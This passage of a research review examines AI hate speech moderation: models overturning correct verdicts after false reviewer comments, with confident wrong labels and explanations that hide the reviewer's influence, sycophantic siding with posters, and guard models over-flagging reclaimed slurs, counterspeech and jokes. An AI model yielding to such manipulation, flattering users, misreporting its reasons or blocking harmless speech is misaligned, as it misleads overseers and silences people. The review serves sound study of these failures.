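Lu and colleagues describe the direction of the bias as stable for most models, but GPT-5.1 is an exception. With the full comment on the Social Bias Inference Corpus, it lost 27.7% of its accuracy on hateful posts and 21.7% on harmless ones. It therefore accepted a false defence for more than a quarter of the hateful posts it had judged correctly. (GPT-5.1 also drafted the arguments about particular posts, which people then checked, and a model may react differently to its own writing.)

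Larger models weren't more robust to the comments. In the Qwen3.5 family (2026), accuracy on the Social Bias Inference Corpus without comments rose from 64.8% for the smallest model to 78.8% for the largest. With the full comment, the smallest model scored 42.6% and the largest 19.6%. The smallest model looked robust only because it labeled nearly everything hateful, which raised its score on hateful posts.

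Qwen3-8B could also be extremely confident in its wrong verdicts. On harmless posts from the Implicit Hate Corpus that it had judged correctly, its average probability for the correct label fell from 0.97 to 0.055 after the full comment. About 5% of these posts kept the right verdict and account for most of that 0.055, so the model must have given its new wrong verdicts an average probability of about 99%. A platform that sends only low-confidence posts to human reviewers would miss most of these mistakes.

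Reading the model's reasons may not help either. When the comment changed the standard, Qwen3-8B's explanations on the Implicit Hate Corpus cited new evidence from the post in about a third of cases and attributed the model's change of answer to the reviewer in only 8%. Someone checking these explanations could easily mistake them for independent readings of the post.

### Whether giving way was a mistake

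A model can be sensible to defer to a reviewer. Suppose the model judges 80% of posts correctly and the reviewer 85%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 100 posts, only the model would be correct on 12 and only the reviewer on 17, so the model should usually defer when they disagree. In the main experiment the reviewers were always wrong, so any deference was penalised.

Lu and colleagues therefore also ran a control in which the same kinds of comment argued for the correct label. The full comments had these effects, calculated from the overall accuracies:

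| Model and collection | Wrong labels corrected after a true comment | Right labels overturned after a false comment |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Social Bias Inference Corpus | 89% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B, Implicit Hate Corpus | 69% | 54% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, Social Bias Inference Corpus | 78% | 42% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, Implicit Hate Corpus | 52% | 41% |

The models clearly respond to reviewers' comments, but they do little to distinguish true comments from false ones. True comments were more persuasive, but mostly not by much. Even this difference may overstate the models' ability to tell them apart, because the posts that a model gets wrong at first are probably closer calls, and Huang and Zhang found that models change their answers more easily on those.

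Another control asked models that had already seen a false comment to reconsider, this time without giving any argument. Neither model returned to its original accuracy. Qwen3-8B's accuracy changed by only 0.4% to 5.5%, while GPT-5.1's fell by a further 9% to 14%. Lu and colleagues conclude that the false comment's influence persists. That seems right, but GPT-5.1's further fall suggests that being asked again also lowers accuracy. Because the team didn't test a neutral request to reconsider before showing the false comment, it is unclear how much of the first fall came from the comment and how much from being asked again.

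A second false comment of a different kind lowered accuracy further, by 18% on average for GPT-5.1 and 30% for Qwen3-8B. A poster who argues over several turns could have a similar effect.

### Why the safeguards helped one class more

Lu and colleagues tried three safeguards against the full comment on two open models. They either showed the model a true comment before the false one, or followed the false comment with a request to recheck the label or to set the reviewer's opinion aside. The accuracies on the Social Bias Inference Corpus were:

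| Condition | Qwen3-8B, hateful | Qwen3-8B, harmless | Gemma 4 E4B, hateful | Gemma 4 E4B, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No comment | 85.2% | 66.6% | 65.0% | 91.5% |
| False comment only | 38.1% | 6.4% | 64.2% | 30.4% |
| True comment before it | 99.8% | 7.6% | 98.7% | 24.2% |
| Request to recheck after it | 35.4% | 21.1% | 64.8% | 35.1% |
| Request to set the reviewer aside after it | 41.6% | 47.0% | 64.8% | 34.3% |

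Adding a true comment raised overall accuracy the most, but it hardly worked as a safeguard. When one reviewer called a post hateful and another defended it, both models labelled nearly all the hateful posts hateful, and most of the harmless ones too. They seem to have followed whichever reviewer made the accusation. The order of the comments can't explain this, because the accusation came first for hateful posts and last for harmless ones. This suggests that a false excuse would do little harm if another reviewer had already objected to the post, but a false accusation would succeed even against a good defence.

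Platforms couldn't use this safeguard as tested, because the added comment gave the models the correct label, which a platform doesn't know in advance. The comment did this even for posts the models had originally misjudged, so both models ended up more accurate on hateful posts than they had been without any comments.

The requests to reconsider mainly helped Qwen3-8B with harmless posts. Its accuracy on these had fallen almost to zero, so it had a lot to regain. But it had also lost 47 points on hateful posts and regained at most 3.5 of them, so the requests may partly have made it more likely to answer "normal". Lu and colleagues attribute this to a built-in leaning in each model towards one label, which the safeguards can't remove. Gemma 4 barely changed in either direction.

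A simpler option would be to rerun the original test in a fresh session without the comment. This would remove the comment's influence completely, but it would also remove the benefit of a true explanation.

Retraining worked much better. After Lu and colleagues trained three open models on examples with reviewers' comments, the full comment lowered accuracy by an average of 0.6% on hateful posts and 4.3% on harmless ones, compared with 59.7% and 92.5% before. However, the test of the retrained models used only false comments. A model that had learned to ignore all reviewers' comments would also do well on it, but would be useless for appeals.

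### From reviewers to posters

The experiment used only text, and its comments came from a reviewer, not a poster. A model might trust a poster less, because the poster has an obvious motive to deny the attack, or more, because assistant training rewards agreeing with the person in the conversation. The results apply more directly to cases where a reviewer repeats the poster's excuse in a case note.

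There is evidence on self-serving explanations outside moderation. On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", people describe a conflict and ask readers whether they were in the wrong. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts in which readers had decided against the poster. On average, the models told posters they were not at fault in 51% of cases. The readers also had only the poster's account, so missing information doesn't explain the difference.

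The models were acting as advisers, though, and had no policy to enforce. Cheng and colleagues also chose only posts where readers had blamed the poster, so every disagreement with the readers counted as siding with the user. A fairer test would also include posters whom the readers had cleared.

In the same team's experiments with 1,604 people, participants rated sycophantic replies as better and trusted the model more. Training an appeals assistant on users' ratings could therefore make it more likely to agree with users.

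A direct test for moderation could build on *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026), in which a model judges whether a speaker's intention is benign, malicious or uncertain when the same joke has different speakers and listeners. Researchers could add an explanation from the speaker, sometimes true and sometimes false, and measure how it changes the model's judgement. Claims to be joking would deserve particular attention, since DogBench's humour prompts drew harmful replies more often than its other types of prompt.

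### Text that accompanies a meme

A poster can also put an explanation in the text above the meme. Xing, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?*, measured what such text does in general. Their benchmark, M3, contains 2,455 memes from X, 4chan and the Chinese platform Weibo, each with the post it appeared in. They gave eight models the meme alone and then the meme with its post. The shares of harmless memes flagged in this table follow from the published precision and recall:

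| Model | Hateful memes found: alone | Hateful memes found: with post | Harmless memes flagged: alone | Harmless memes flagged: with post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 (2025) | 42% | 60% | 4% | 11% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 80% | 89% | 6% | 20% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) | 83% | 87% | 9% | 15% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B (2025) | 58% | 63% | 1% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B (2025) | 76% | 61% | 24% | 9% |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B (2024) | 98% | 45% | 70% | 23% |

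Overall accuracy fell for five of the eight models, rose for two and stayed the same for one. Xing and colleagues call the effect on this yes-or-no task negligible, but the mix of errors changed a great deal. Four models in the table flagged more memes, both hateful and harmless, when they saw the post, and the other two flagged fewer of both. Only Gemini 3 became clearly better at telling hateful memes from harmless ones. Six of the eight models did worse at naming the kind of hate when they saw the post.

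The post should have helped, because the labelling process took it into account, and some memes count as hateful only because of what the poster wrote. But AI models proposed the labels, and people settled disagreements and checked the results. One of those models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was also tested and had the highest accuracy, so its score is weak evidence of how well it identifies hateful memes.

M3 doesn't test innocent explanations. More than half of its memes come from a 4chan board where hostility is often open, so the poster's text is more likely to add hate than to excuse it. M3 does suggest that models struggle to combine a meme with the poster's text, and a model with this problem could easily misjudge a true explanation as well as a false one.

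*Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) found that adding background information written by a language model introduced errors of two kinds. On a set of text posts, the best system with this background missed 158 hateful posts that the system without it had caught, and flagged 187 harmless posts that the other had passed, each about 4% of the test set. Many of the missed posts were short and openly hateful, and the long background may have made them look like descriptions of hate. A long, neutral-sounding explanation from a poster might have the same effect, though the study didn't test this.

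### A prosecutor, a defender and a judge

Sun and colleagues, who made the H-VLI collection, propose a method called ARCADE that gives every suspicious post both an accusation and an innocent explanation. One copy of a model acts as a prosecutor who presumes guilt, another acts as a defender who presumes innocence, and a judge reads their arguments together with the post.

The prosecutor first scans the post for open hate. If it finds any, it makes one accusation, the defender replies once and the judge decides. If not, the prosecutor looks for hidden hate. If it finds none, the case ends, which happened with nearly half of the posts whose text, picture and combination were all harmless. Otherwise, the prosecutor and defender argue for up to three rounds.

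This table compares each model's accuracy on H-VLI alone with its accuracy as the judge in ARCADE. As before, every "normal" post is harmless although one part looks hateful on its own, and in "hard" posts the combination reverses the meaning of both parts:

| Judge | Easy | Normal | Hard | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 94.7% → 89.6% | 39.5% → 77.1% | 61.5% → 78.8% | 76.4% → 85.0% |
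| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 91.1% → 87.5% | 61.3% → 74.0% | 78.1% → 79.4% | 81.9% → 83.0% |
| GPT-5-mini (2025) | 94.9% → 94.4% | 31.8% → 72.6% | 12.4% → 61.8% | 67.6% → 84.5% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 93.6% → 92.6% | 50.7% → 87.2% | 24.8% → 69.1% | 74.3% → 88.1% |

The large gains on normal posts mean less over-flagging, but some judges also missed more hateful posts. GPT-4o flagged about 35% of all harmless posts on its own and 16% as a judge, but the share of hateful posts it missed rose from 5.6% to 13.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro also missed more hateful posts, while GPT-5-mini improved on both measures. GPT-5's scores are harder to compare because it often refused to answer when working alone.

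On the memes from Facebook's 2020 challenge, ARCADE mostly changed which mistakes GPT-5-mini made. Accuracy on 1,000 test memes rose only from 75.8% to 77.1%, a difference that could be chance. But the model found 82% of the hateful memes, up from 66%, and flagged 28% of the harmless ones, up from about 15%, so hearing from a defender evidently doesn't always make a judge more lenient.

Sun and colleagues also tested which parts of the method mattered, using the task in which the judge names the type of hate. With Qwen3-VL-Plus (2025) in every role, accuracy was 70.6% without a debate, 78.0% with one round and 80.0% with three, but 77.8% with four. Most of the benefit came from the first round. Forcing every post through the long debate reduced accuracy to 74.5%, perhaps because the prosecutor and defender read too much into simple posts.

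Having a strong judge mattered more than having strong advocates. Accuracy was 73.8% when the weaker Qwen-VL-Plus argued and Qwen3-VL-Plus judged, but 70.3% when they swapped roles. This may also explain why the true comments in Lu and colleagues' experiment didn't protect harmless posts, since the models choosing between the two reviewers were small.

ARCADE takes several model calls per post, which would be expensive on a large platform. Its defender argues for innocence every time, so the mere fact that it offers a harmless reading is no evidence that the post is harmless, whereas real posters may reveal something by what they choose to say. Removing only the defender would show how many hateful posts the judge lets through because of an innocent explanation, but none of the published variants does this.

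## Flagging of humour, reclaimed slurs and counterspeech by mistake

A reviewer's false accusation can lead a model to flag a harmless post, but models also flag such posts when nobody has complained. Many of these mistakes seem to happen because a slur or the name of a group raises the model's score regardless of how the sentence uses it.

### How one word decides the score

Training can easily produce a classifier that reacts to a slur regardless of how it is used. Suppose that 1,000 training posts contain a certain slur, and 950 of them are hateful. A classifier that labels all 1,000 hateful will be right about 95% of them but wrong about all 50 harmless ones. Learning to tell the uses apart would correct at most those 50 errors, so ordinary training does little to encourage it. The same can happen with a group's name if most of the training posts that mention the group attack it.

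Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, tested how strongly slurs affect AutoMod, the automatic chat filter on the video streaming site Twitch. They took 110 offensive messages that AutoMod had let through and replaced each group's ordinary name with a slur for that group. AutoMod then blocked all 110. Both versions deserved blocking, so the test shows that a slur is enough to trigger the filter, but not that the filter was wrong to block the altered messages.

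Ordinary group names can also lead to mistaken flags. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that the services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. All five missed implicit hate. They also over-flagged counterspeech, reclaimed slurs and content about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people, although OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest. A system that relies on such words would make both mistakes, because politely phrased hate contains few of them, while people who discuss their own lives or object to hate use them often.

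### Repeating hate to oppose it

People who write counterspeech usually have to name what they oppose. The sentence "Stop telling immigrants to go home" contains the name of a group and a hostile phrase, and only the first two words show that the writer objects.

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. A man who calls his neighbour a witch uses the word, while the neighbour who reports the insult only mentions it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), cited by Chance and Chang, describe the consequence in their title, *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, and add that teaching the distinction helps. People make this mistake too. Both humans and machines silence people who share encounters with racism, according to the title of a 2024 paper by Lee, Gligorić and colleagues, cited in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of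 Social Issues* (2025).

Forster, Quintino Gouveia and colleagues (2026), at the Paris university Sciences Po, found examples of mistaken flagging by Grok, xAI's chatbot. One post accused someone of working with neo-Nazis on a documentary, and another mocked "nazi wannabes" for their hypocrisy about Israel. Grok labelled both as hate speech against Jews.

*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) includes a post whose writer imitates neo-Nazis by stringing together the slurs they use, then condemns them for talking that way. Perspective's score for this post was 0.62 higher than the share of annotators who wanted it reported. The researchers chose these examples because people and models disagreed about them, so the examples don't show how often models make the mistake.

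### Reclaimed slurs and the people they were meant to insult

"Queer" began as an insult, but many gay people now use it with pride. Chance and colleagues distinguish this kind of reclamation, which presents the word as an acceptable name for the group, from reclamation as camaraderie, in which members use a word with each other that they wouldn't accept from outsiders. The n-word is the best-known example of the second kind.

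Chance and colleagues selected 100 posts for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word for gay men, and the b-word for women. Between six and nine members of the relevant community labelled each set. Chance and Chang then used the majority vote as the correct answer when they audited four guard models and four general ones. About 59% of the posts counted as reclaimed and the rest as derogatory.

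They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C),

where A is the share of posts on which the model and the majority agree, and C is the share on which they would agree by chance. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would be right 59% of the time, but A and C would then both be 0.59, so κ would be 0.

Across all three slurs, agreement (κ) ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. It was highest for the b-word. For the f-word it was low, and negative for some model families. For the n-word it was negative for nearly every system, and the highest score, from Llama 3, was only 0.04.

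WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post. Its accuracy was 37%, lower than the 41% that flagging everything would have achieved. The result is weak evidence of how well it checks requests to chatbots, its main purpose, but a platform that used it on posts would delete all reclaimed slurs. Llama Guard 3 also flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word at high rates, although its own definition of hate covers only content that demeans or dehumanizes people. OpenAI's Omni-Moderation also made the opposite mistake, giving many derogatory posts with the b-word a hate score near zero.

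Chance and Chang conclude that the systems fail most on language reclaimed within Black communities. That may be right, but the labels are weak evidence for it. When Chance and colleagues merged the two kinds of reclamation, agreement among the annotators, on a scale similar to κ, was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word. The systems' agreement with the majority vote is also highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word. If six Black annotators agree no more often than they would at random, even a good model can't match their majority vote much more often than that. The annotators' disagreement doesn't explain WildGuard's performance, since it flagged every reclaimed post regardless of how they had voted.

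The posts are also harder to classify than those in an ordinary feed, because 141 of the 300 come from DynaHate, a collection of sentences people wrote to fool hate speech classifiers. GPT-4o (2024) and the other systems are old, so newer ones may do considerably better.

### What the definitions changed

Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use raised the F1 score for identifying reclaimed posts by 0.11 to 0.27 for GPT-4o, Gemma 2, Omni-Moderation and ShieldGemma, but lowered it for Llama 3 and WildChat. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 did not support adding definitions.

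ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64 after Chance and Chang added a statement to its policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model had become more lenient towards slurs in general, which raised its score because most of the posts were reclaimed, but it hadn't become much better at recognising reclaimed language. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 on average for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones, and for posts with the n-word the two drops were almost the same (0.15 and 0.13). On a platform where most slurs were insults, the same change could do more harm than good.

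The models' stated reasons borrowed heavily from the definitions. "Reclamatory", a word that appears only in the longer prompt, became the most characteristic term in the reasons for labelling n-word posts *derogatory*. Such explanations show a moderator that the model was given the definition, but don't show whether it understood the post.

*What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?* tested Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B (both 2024) with seven definitions of hate speech from platforms, laws and theory. The models' overall performance varied little between definitions, and posts whose meaning depends on context remained difficult under all seven. Both models are small, but the result supports Chance and Chang's view that a better definition can't supply the missing context.

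### Seven systems and a kind word

Chance and Chang found that the choice of system mattered more than whether it was a guard model or a general one. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) give evidence from a much larger test that systems disagree. They generated over 1.3 million sentences about 125 groups from templates such as "All [group] are [phrase]". Most were hateful, but about 319,000 were positive and 60,000 neutral. Seven systems scored them from 0 to 1: the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, Perspective, and the general models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3 (all 2024).

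For positive sentences without slurs, five systems gave average scores below 0.02, while Mistral's moderation service and Perspective averaged about 0.1. Praise of hateful groups accounts for part of the gap. Mistral's service gave more than 0.99 to positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan, while OpenAI's gave them 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes count high scores for such sentences as false positives, but many moderators would want to remove praise of the Klan.

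The systems' scores differed much more when the positive sentence contained a slur, as in "All [slur] are great people." When the slur was for Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored such sentences from 0.855 to 0.998, while OpenAI's moderation service scored them from 0.018 to 0.142. The Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* identifies Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's service as the two that treat slurs as harmful even in a positive context.

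A high score for these sentences isn't clearly a mistake either. Fasching and Lelkes class them as implicit hate, since an outsider who uses a slur to praise a group still insults it. A member of the group might say the same thing with affection, but these sentences were generated, so there is no speaker whose identity could settle how to read them. The comparison does show that a platform's choice of supplier can decide whether such a post stays up, even if the platform's written rules stay the same.

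### Twitch's filter on real and invented messages

Twitch lets each streamer decide how strictly AutoMod filters the chat. Shukla and colleagues set up private channels that nobody else could see and sent AutoMod over 107,000 messages from four collections, using the strictest setting. The last column follows from the published share of harmless messages that AutoMod let through:

| Collection | Hateful messages blocked | Harmless messages blocked |
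|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen, written by a model | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 6% | 3% |
| All four | 22% | 16% |

On DynaHate, AutoMod blocked hateful and harmless messages at the same rate, so its verdicts didn't help tell them apart. Nearly 73% of the harmless DynaHate messages it blocked contained profanity, while about 90% of all the hateful messages it missed contained none. For example, AutoMod blocked "All LGBTQ people should live freely" but allowed a message asking for separate classes for trans students so that they wouldn't "gross me out".

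Twitch's guidelines allow sensitive words in an empowering sense when the intent is clear. To test this, Shukla and colleagues chose 20 sensitive phrases, none of them slurs, and had GPT-4o write harmless sentences around them, some educational and some empowering. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest. Because every sentence was built around one of only 20 phrases, the exact rates depend a lot on which phrases the researchers chose. The 16% in the table is a better guide for ordinary harmless messages, though the messages behind it also come from collections about hate speech and not from everyday chat about games.

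AutoMod also assessed each message on its own. It blocked the same 35 of 100 hateful messages whether or not harmless ones were sent between them. It therefore doesn't take the earlier conversation into account when a viewer quotes an insult to object to it.

A better filter was already possible when the test ran, from December 2024 to January 2025. Seven open language models given Twitch's guidelines in the prompt found at least 72% of the hateful messages in a comparison where AutoMod found 24%. But live chat needs almost immediate decisions, and a large model may be too slow or too expensive.

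### Jokes that models took seriously

A joke can be harmless even when the speaker is outside the group and isn't reclaiming a slur. In one post from Forster and colleagues' sample, someone takes out their braids, swears about the work, calls themselves "ghetto" and adds a laughing emoji. The human annotators inferred from the braids that the writer was probably Black and was making fun of themselves. The models flagged the post, probably because of the swearing and the word "ghetto".

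The sample contained 500 posts from Twitter and Gab. Two of the five students in the group independently labelled each post as normal, offensive or hate speech, and Grok and Claude labelled all 500. According to the project's chapter *Quantitative Analysis*, Grok labelled 237 of the 500 posts (47%) as hate speech and Claude labelled 173 (35%). The students agreed on 349 posts and labelled only 20 of those (6%) as hate speech.

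Most of the gap comes from posts that the students found offensive but not hateful. Among the posts the students agreed on, they considered 73% of those that Grok called hate speech merely offensive and about 16% entirely normal. For Claude, the figures were 81% and about 7%. If the students are right, all of these posts should stay up under a rule that bans only hate speech.

The students may be wrong, however. Paid crowdworkers had earlier labelled 28.3% of 339 of the same posts as hate speech, while the students labelled 5.6% of them that way. Claude's rate is much closer to the crowdworkers'. The students also labelled a post containing two ethnic slurs as normal, and may have overlooked the slurs, according to the chapter *Qualitative analysis*.

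The prompt didn't define hate speech. A platform would supply its own definition, which could narrow the gap. The chapter *Annotation* also doesn't name the versions of Grok and Claude. The evidence on humour is weaker than the evidence on hate speech in general, because the group found many jokes among the posts with the most disagreement but didn't count how many jokes the models judged correctly.

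The same chapter summarises a more favourable test by Muminovic (2025) on 5,080 YouTube comments. Claude 3 Opus (2024) wrongly flagged only 2.2% of the harmless comments, the lowest rate of the three models tested. It had trouble with sarcasm and exaggeration and missed 28% of the harmful comments, so its low false-alarm rate came partly from flagging less.

### When the joke is in a picture

These audits used text alone. Memes are harder to judge because the picture may be the only sign that the words are a joke. The Turkish flag was that sign in the "two buttons" meme, which Facebook wrongly removed. Models also wrongly flagged satire in H-VLI and counterspeech in FBHM. However, researchers built both collections to be difficult, so these tests don't measure how often models flag ordinary funny memes.

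The instructions a model receives can also change which memes it flags. The University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026) describes a test in which six models, some of them able to read images, judged thousands of examples of hateful text and memes while playing people with different political views. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but precision and recall shifted in line with the ideology each model was given. A platform that checked only accuracy after rewriting its prompt could miss that the model had started flagging more satire of one side.

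### The case for being strict

Systems that flag every slur are defensible. Software can't verify who is speaking, so anyone could use an exception for members of a group by pretending to be one. A slur can also hurt people who come across it, whatever the speaker meant. A Black teenager who sees the n-word in a comment section may not know whether the writer is Black, and may dislike the word from anyone.

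Chance and colleagues' annotations allow a partial test of this defence. The annotators said whether they would want a model to report each post, first supposing that the author belonged to the group and then supposing that the author didn't. For the n-word and the f-word, fewer of them wanted a report when the author was a member. The table shows the average gap between Perspective's score for a post and the share of annotators who would report it, so a lower number means a closer match:

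| Slur | Gap if the author is a member | Gap if the author is an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| n-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| b-word | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| f-word | 0.31 | 0.30 |

Perspective scored posts containing the n-word much as the annotators would have if all the authors were outsiders. It gave every such post a score of at least 0.40.

Not knowing who wrote a post doesn't justify assuming that an outsider did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of annotators would report a post if its author were Black and 70% if not, and that 80% of the people who write such posts are Black. If the author is unknown, the expected share of annotators who would report it is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 70% = 30%, which is much closer to 20% than to 70%. The real numbers will vary by platform and slur, but a strict system in effect assumes that none of these authors are Black.

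Missing information about the speaker also explains only some of the mistakes. Chance and Chang's longer prompt told the models to assume that the author was a member of the group, as the annotators had done when they labelled the posts. If ignorance of the speaker were the whole problem, this should have solved it. Yet only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation then did better than a program that always answers "reclaimed", and Llama 3 and WildChat got worse. (The prompt added the definitions at the same time, so the effect of the assumption alone is unknown.)

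More capable models may use such information better. *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation* reports that GPT-4o takes the author's race into account when it judges reclaimed slurs, much as human annotators do. *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations* (Davidson, 2025) compared models with 1,854 people on simulated posts that varied the slur and the user's demographics. It also found that models can judge in context much as people do. But some models responded especially strongly to visual signs of identity, and a racist can easily use someone else's photograph. Chance and colleagues oppose using software to predict who belongs to a group, because it would support surveillance.

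A system may not need to know the author's identity if it can tell whether the post is derogatory. Annotators tended to treat derogatory posts the same way whoever wrote them, although with so few posts and annotators this finding wasn't statistically significant. They also agreed more about whether a post was derogatory than about whether the slur was reclaimed.

The point about bystanders has stronger support. Annotators from the same community often disagreed about whether to report a post, even when they supposed that its author was a member. One trans interviewee didn't reclaim the f-word and saw it as belonging more to gay men, so a gay man's friendly use of it could still hurt a trans reader. Another interviewee doubted that preventing this harm would justify harming people who use the word for their own reasons.

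Platforms could instead let readers hide slurs from their own feeds, which would protect bystanders without deleting anything. But a participant in a user study cited by Chance and colleagues pointed out that a filter for the n-word would be a particular problem for African Americans who use it in a reclaimed way, because it would hide their posts along with the racist ones.

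## Whose reading counts as the correct label

Someone has to decide whether a meme is hateful before anyone can tell whether a model was wrong to flag it or wrong to accept an innocent explanation for it. The correct label could depend on what the author meant, what an ordinary reader understands, what the targeted group understands, or what the written policy forbids.

### Four answers for one meme

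In an invented example, a man in Leeds whose parents came from India posts a photograph of an Indian train with dozens of passengers on the roof. The caption reads "My cousins are coming for the weekend." He is teasing his own family, but the post doesn't mention his background, and a local news page shares it with thousands of people.

| Source of the label | Label for the train meme |
|---|---|
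| The author's intent | Harmless, because he is joking about his relatives |
| The ordinary reader | Probably hateful, because it seems to mock immigrants for arriving in crowds |
| The targeted group | Divided, because some people recognise their own family and others recognise a joke from school bullies |
| The written policy | Probably allowed under Meta's rules, since it has no slur, no comparison to animals and no call for exclusion |

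If a man who wants Indians to leave Britain had posted the same picture and caption, the label based on intent would change to hateful, and the other three could stay the same. This makes intent hard to use in a dataset, because researchers usually can't ask a meme's author what they meant, and annotators have to guess. *Human-Centered Multimodal Fusion for Sexism Detection in Memes* (2026) reports agreement on 3,984 memes, each labelled by six people. Agreement on whether a meme was sexist was only fair, with a kappa of 0.28. On whether the author was promoting sexism or condemning it, kappa fell to about 0.19. Some of that disagreement comes from the first question, because the question about intention depends on it.

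Researchers can survey ordinary readers, but most of them would label a successful dog whistle harmless. Members of the targeted group are more likely to know a stereotype's history, but they may disagree with each other, as annotators did about reclaimed slurs. Researchers also have to choose where to survey them, such as in Leeds or Mumbai.

The policy partly depends on the other three. Meta's exceptions refer to the speaker's intention, and the Oversight Board wants the rules to cover what people would reasonably understand. Still, the policy is the best standard for testing whether a model does a platform's moderation job, because it is what the platform has told everyone to follow. Researchers can't use it to judge whether the rules themselves are any good, so they also need to know how readers and targets interpret the meme.

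### Asking for an opinion or giving a rule

Annotators can give their own view of a post or apply someone else's rule to it. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues call these approaches descriptive and prescriptive in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021). They argue that researchers should choose one and state which, because a dataset that mixes them is neither a survey of opinion nor a consistent application of a rule.

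In one experiment, three groups of 20 people labeled the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful, and agreed with each other 74% of the time on average. The second group had detailed guidelines and agreed 94% of the time. The third group had only a short definition of hate speech and agreed 72.5% of the time, no more often than the first group, so they evidently fell back on their own views.

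Asking annotators for their own opinions helps show who objects to what. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which non-Black annotators were more likely than Black annotators to rate African American English as toxic, a difference that a strict rulebook might have hidden. But when two annotators disagree, nobody can tell from the labels alone whether they hold different views or one of them was careless.

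Labels made by following guidelines are better for training a model to apply a policy. When annotators disagree, either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear, and the team can fix either problem. But the guidelines can become very long. The ones Facebook's moderators used, which a whistleblower shared in 2021, ran to 300 pages.

Labels can be wrong even when reviewers agree on what a rule means. Around 40 reviewers agreed that the Knin video broke no rule, apparently because they all misread the policy in the same way. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they applied to each item. Such a record might have exposed the misreading sooner.

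### Agreement beyond chance

Raw percentages make agreement look better than it is, because two people who label at random will sometimes agree. Kappa (κ) corrects for this by counting only the agreement beyond chance. Suppose two people each call 20% of posts hateful. By chance, both would say "hateful" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of posts and "harmless" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 74% of posts,

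κ = (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.19.

If they agree on 94%, κ is 0.81. Röttger and colleagues reported similar values for their groups, 0.20 for personal opinions and 0.78 for detailed guidelines. Chance alone would produce most of the 74% agreement.

This version, Cohen's kappa, compares two annotators, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more. Values for collections of memes and similar posts vary enormously:

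| Collection | Who labelled it | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| MMHS150K, tweets with pictures | Three crowdworkers per tweet | 0.15 |
| 5,000 of the same tweets, relabelled | Two trained annotators per tweet | 0.40 |
| Hateful Memes Challenge | Annotators with four hours of training | 0.68 |
| H-VLI before filtering | Three graduate students per post | 0.59 |
| H-VLI after filtering | The same students | 0.94 |

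MMHS150K's low score has several likely causes. Gomez, Gibert and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Hate Speech Detection in Multimodal Publications*, gathered the tweets by searching for 51 terms common in hate speech, so the crowdworkers who labeled them often had to tell hateful uses of a word from harmless ones. The crowdworkers received a definition and some examples, but several marked any tweet that contained a slur as hateful. For the Hateful Memes Challenge, Kiela and colleagues removed memes with slurs before anyone rated them and gave their annotators three practice rounds with feedback.

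Training seems to help annotators agree. For *Deciphering Implicit Hate*, Botelho, Vidgen and Hale (2021) had the tweets relabelled by people with at least four weeks of training and a detailed codebook, and kappa rose to 0.40. That is still well below 0.68, although they had deliberately included more covert hate.

Small differences between such scores mean little, because kappa also depends on the mix of posts and the number of possible labels. In *HateBR* (2021), a collection of Brazilian Instagram comments, kappa was 0.74 for judging whether a comment was offensive but 0.46 for judging how offensive it was. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports 0.50 for sorting posts from several countries into hateful, offensive and neutral, so a value around 0.5 is still normal.

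### What filtering removes

The highest agreement score in the table comes from discarding posts. Sun and colleagues started H-VLI with 8,802 posts and dropped 364 for poor quality, 2,593 for lack of consensus and 276 because the annotators' majority didn't match the intended label, leaving 5,569. This raised kappa from 0.59 to 0.94, though the annotators were no better at judging memes. When the team had a new batch of 500 posts labelled without hints from AI models, filtering also raised kappa to 0.94, from 0.57.

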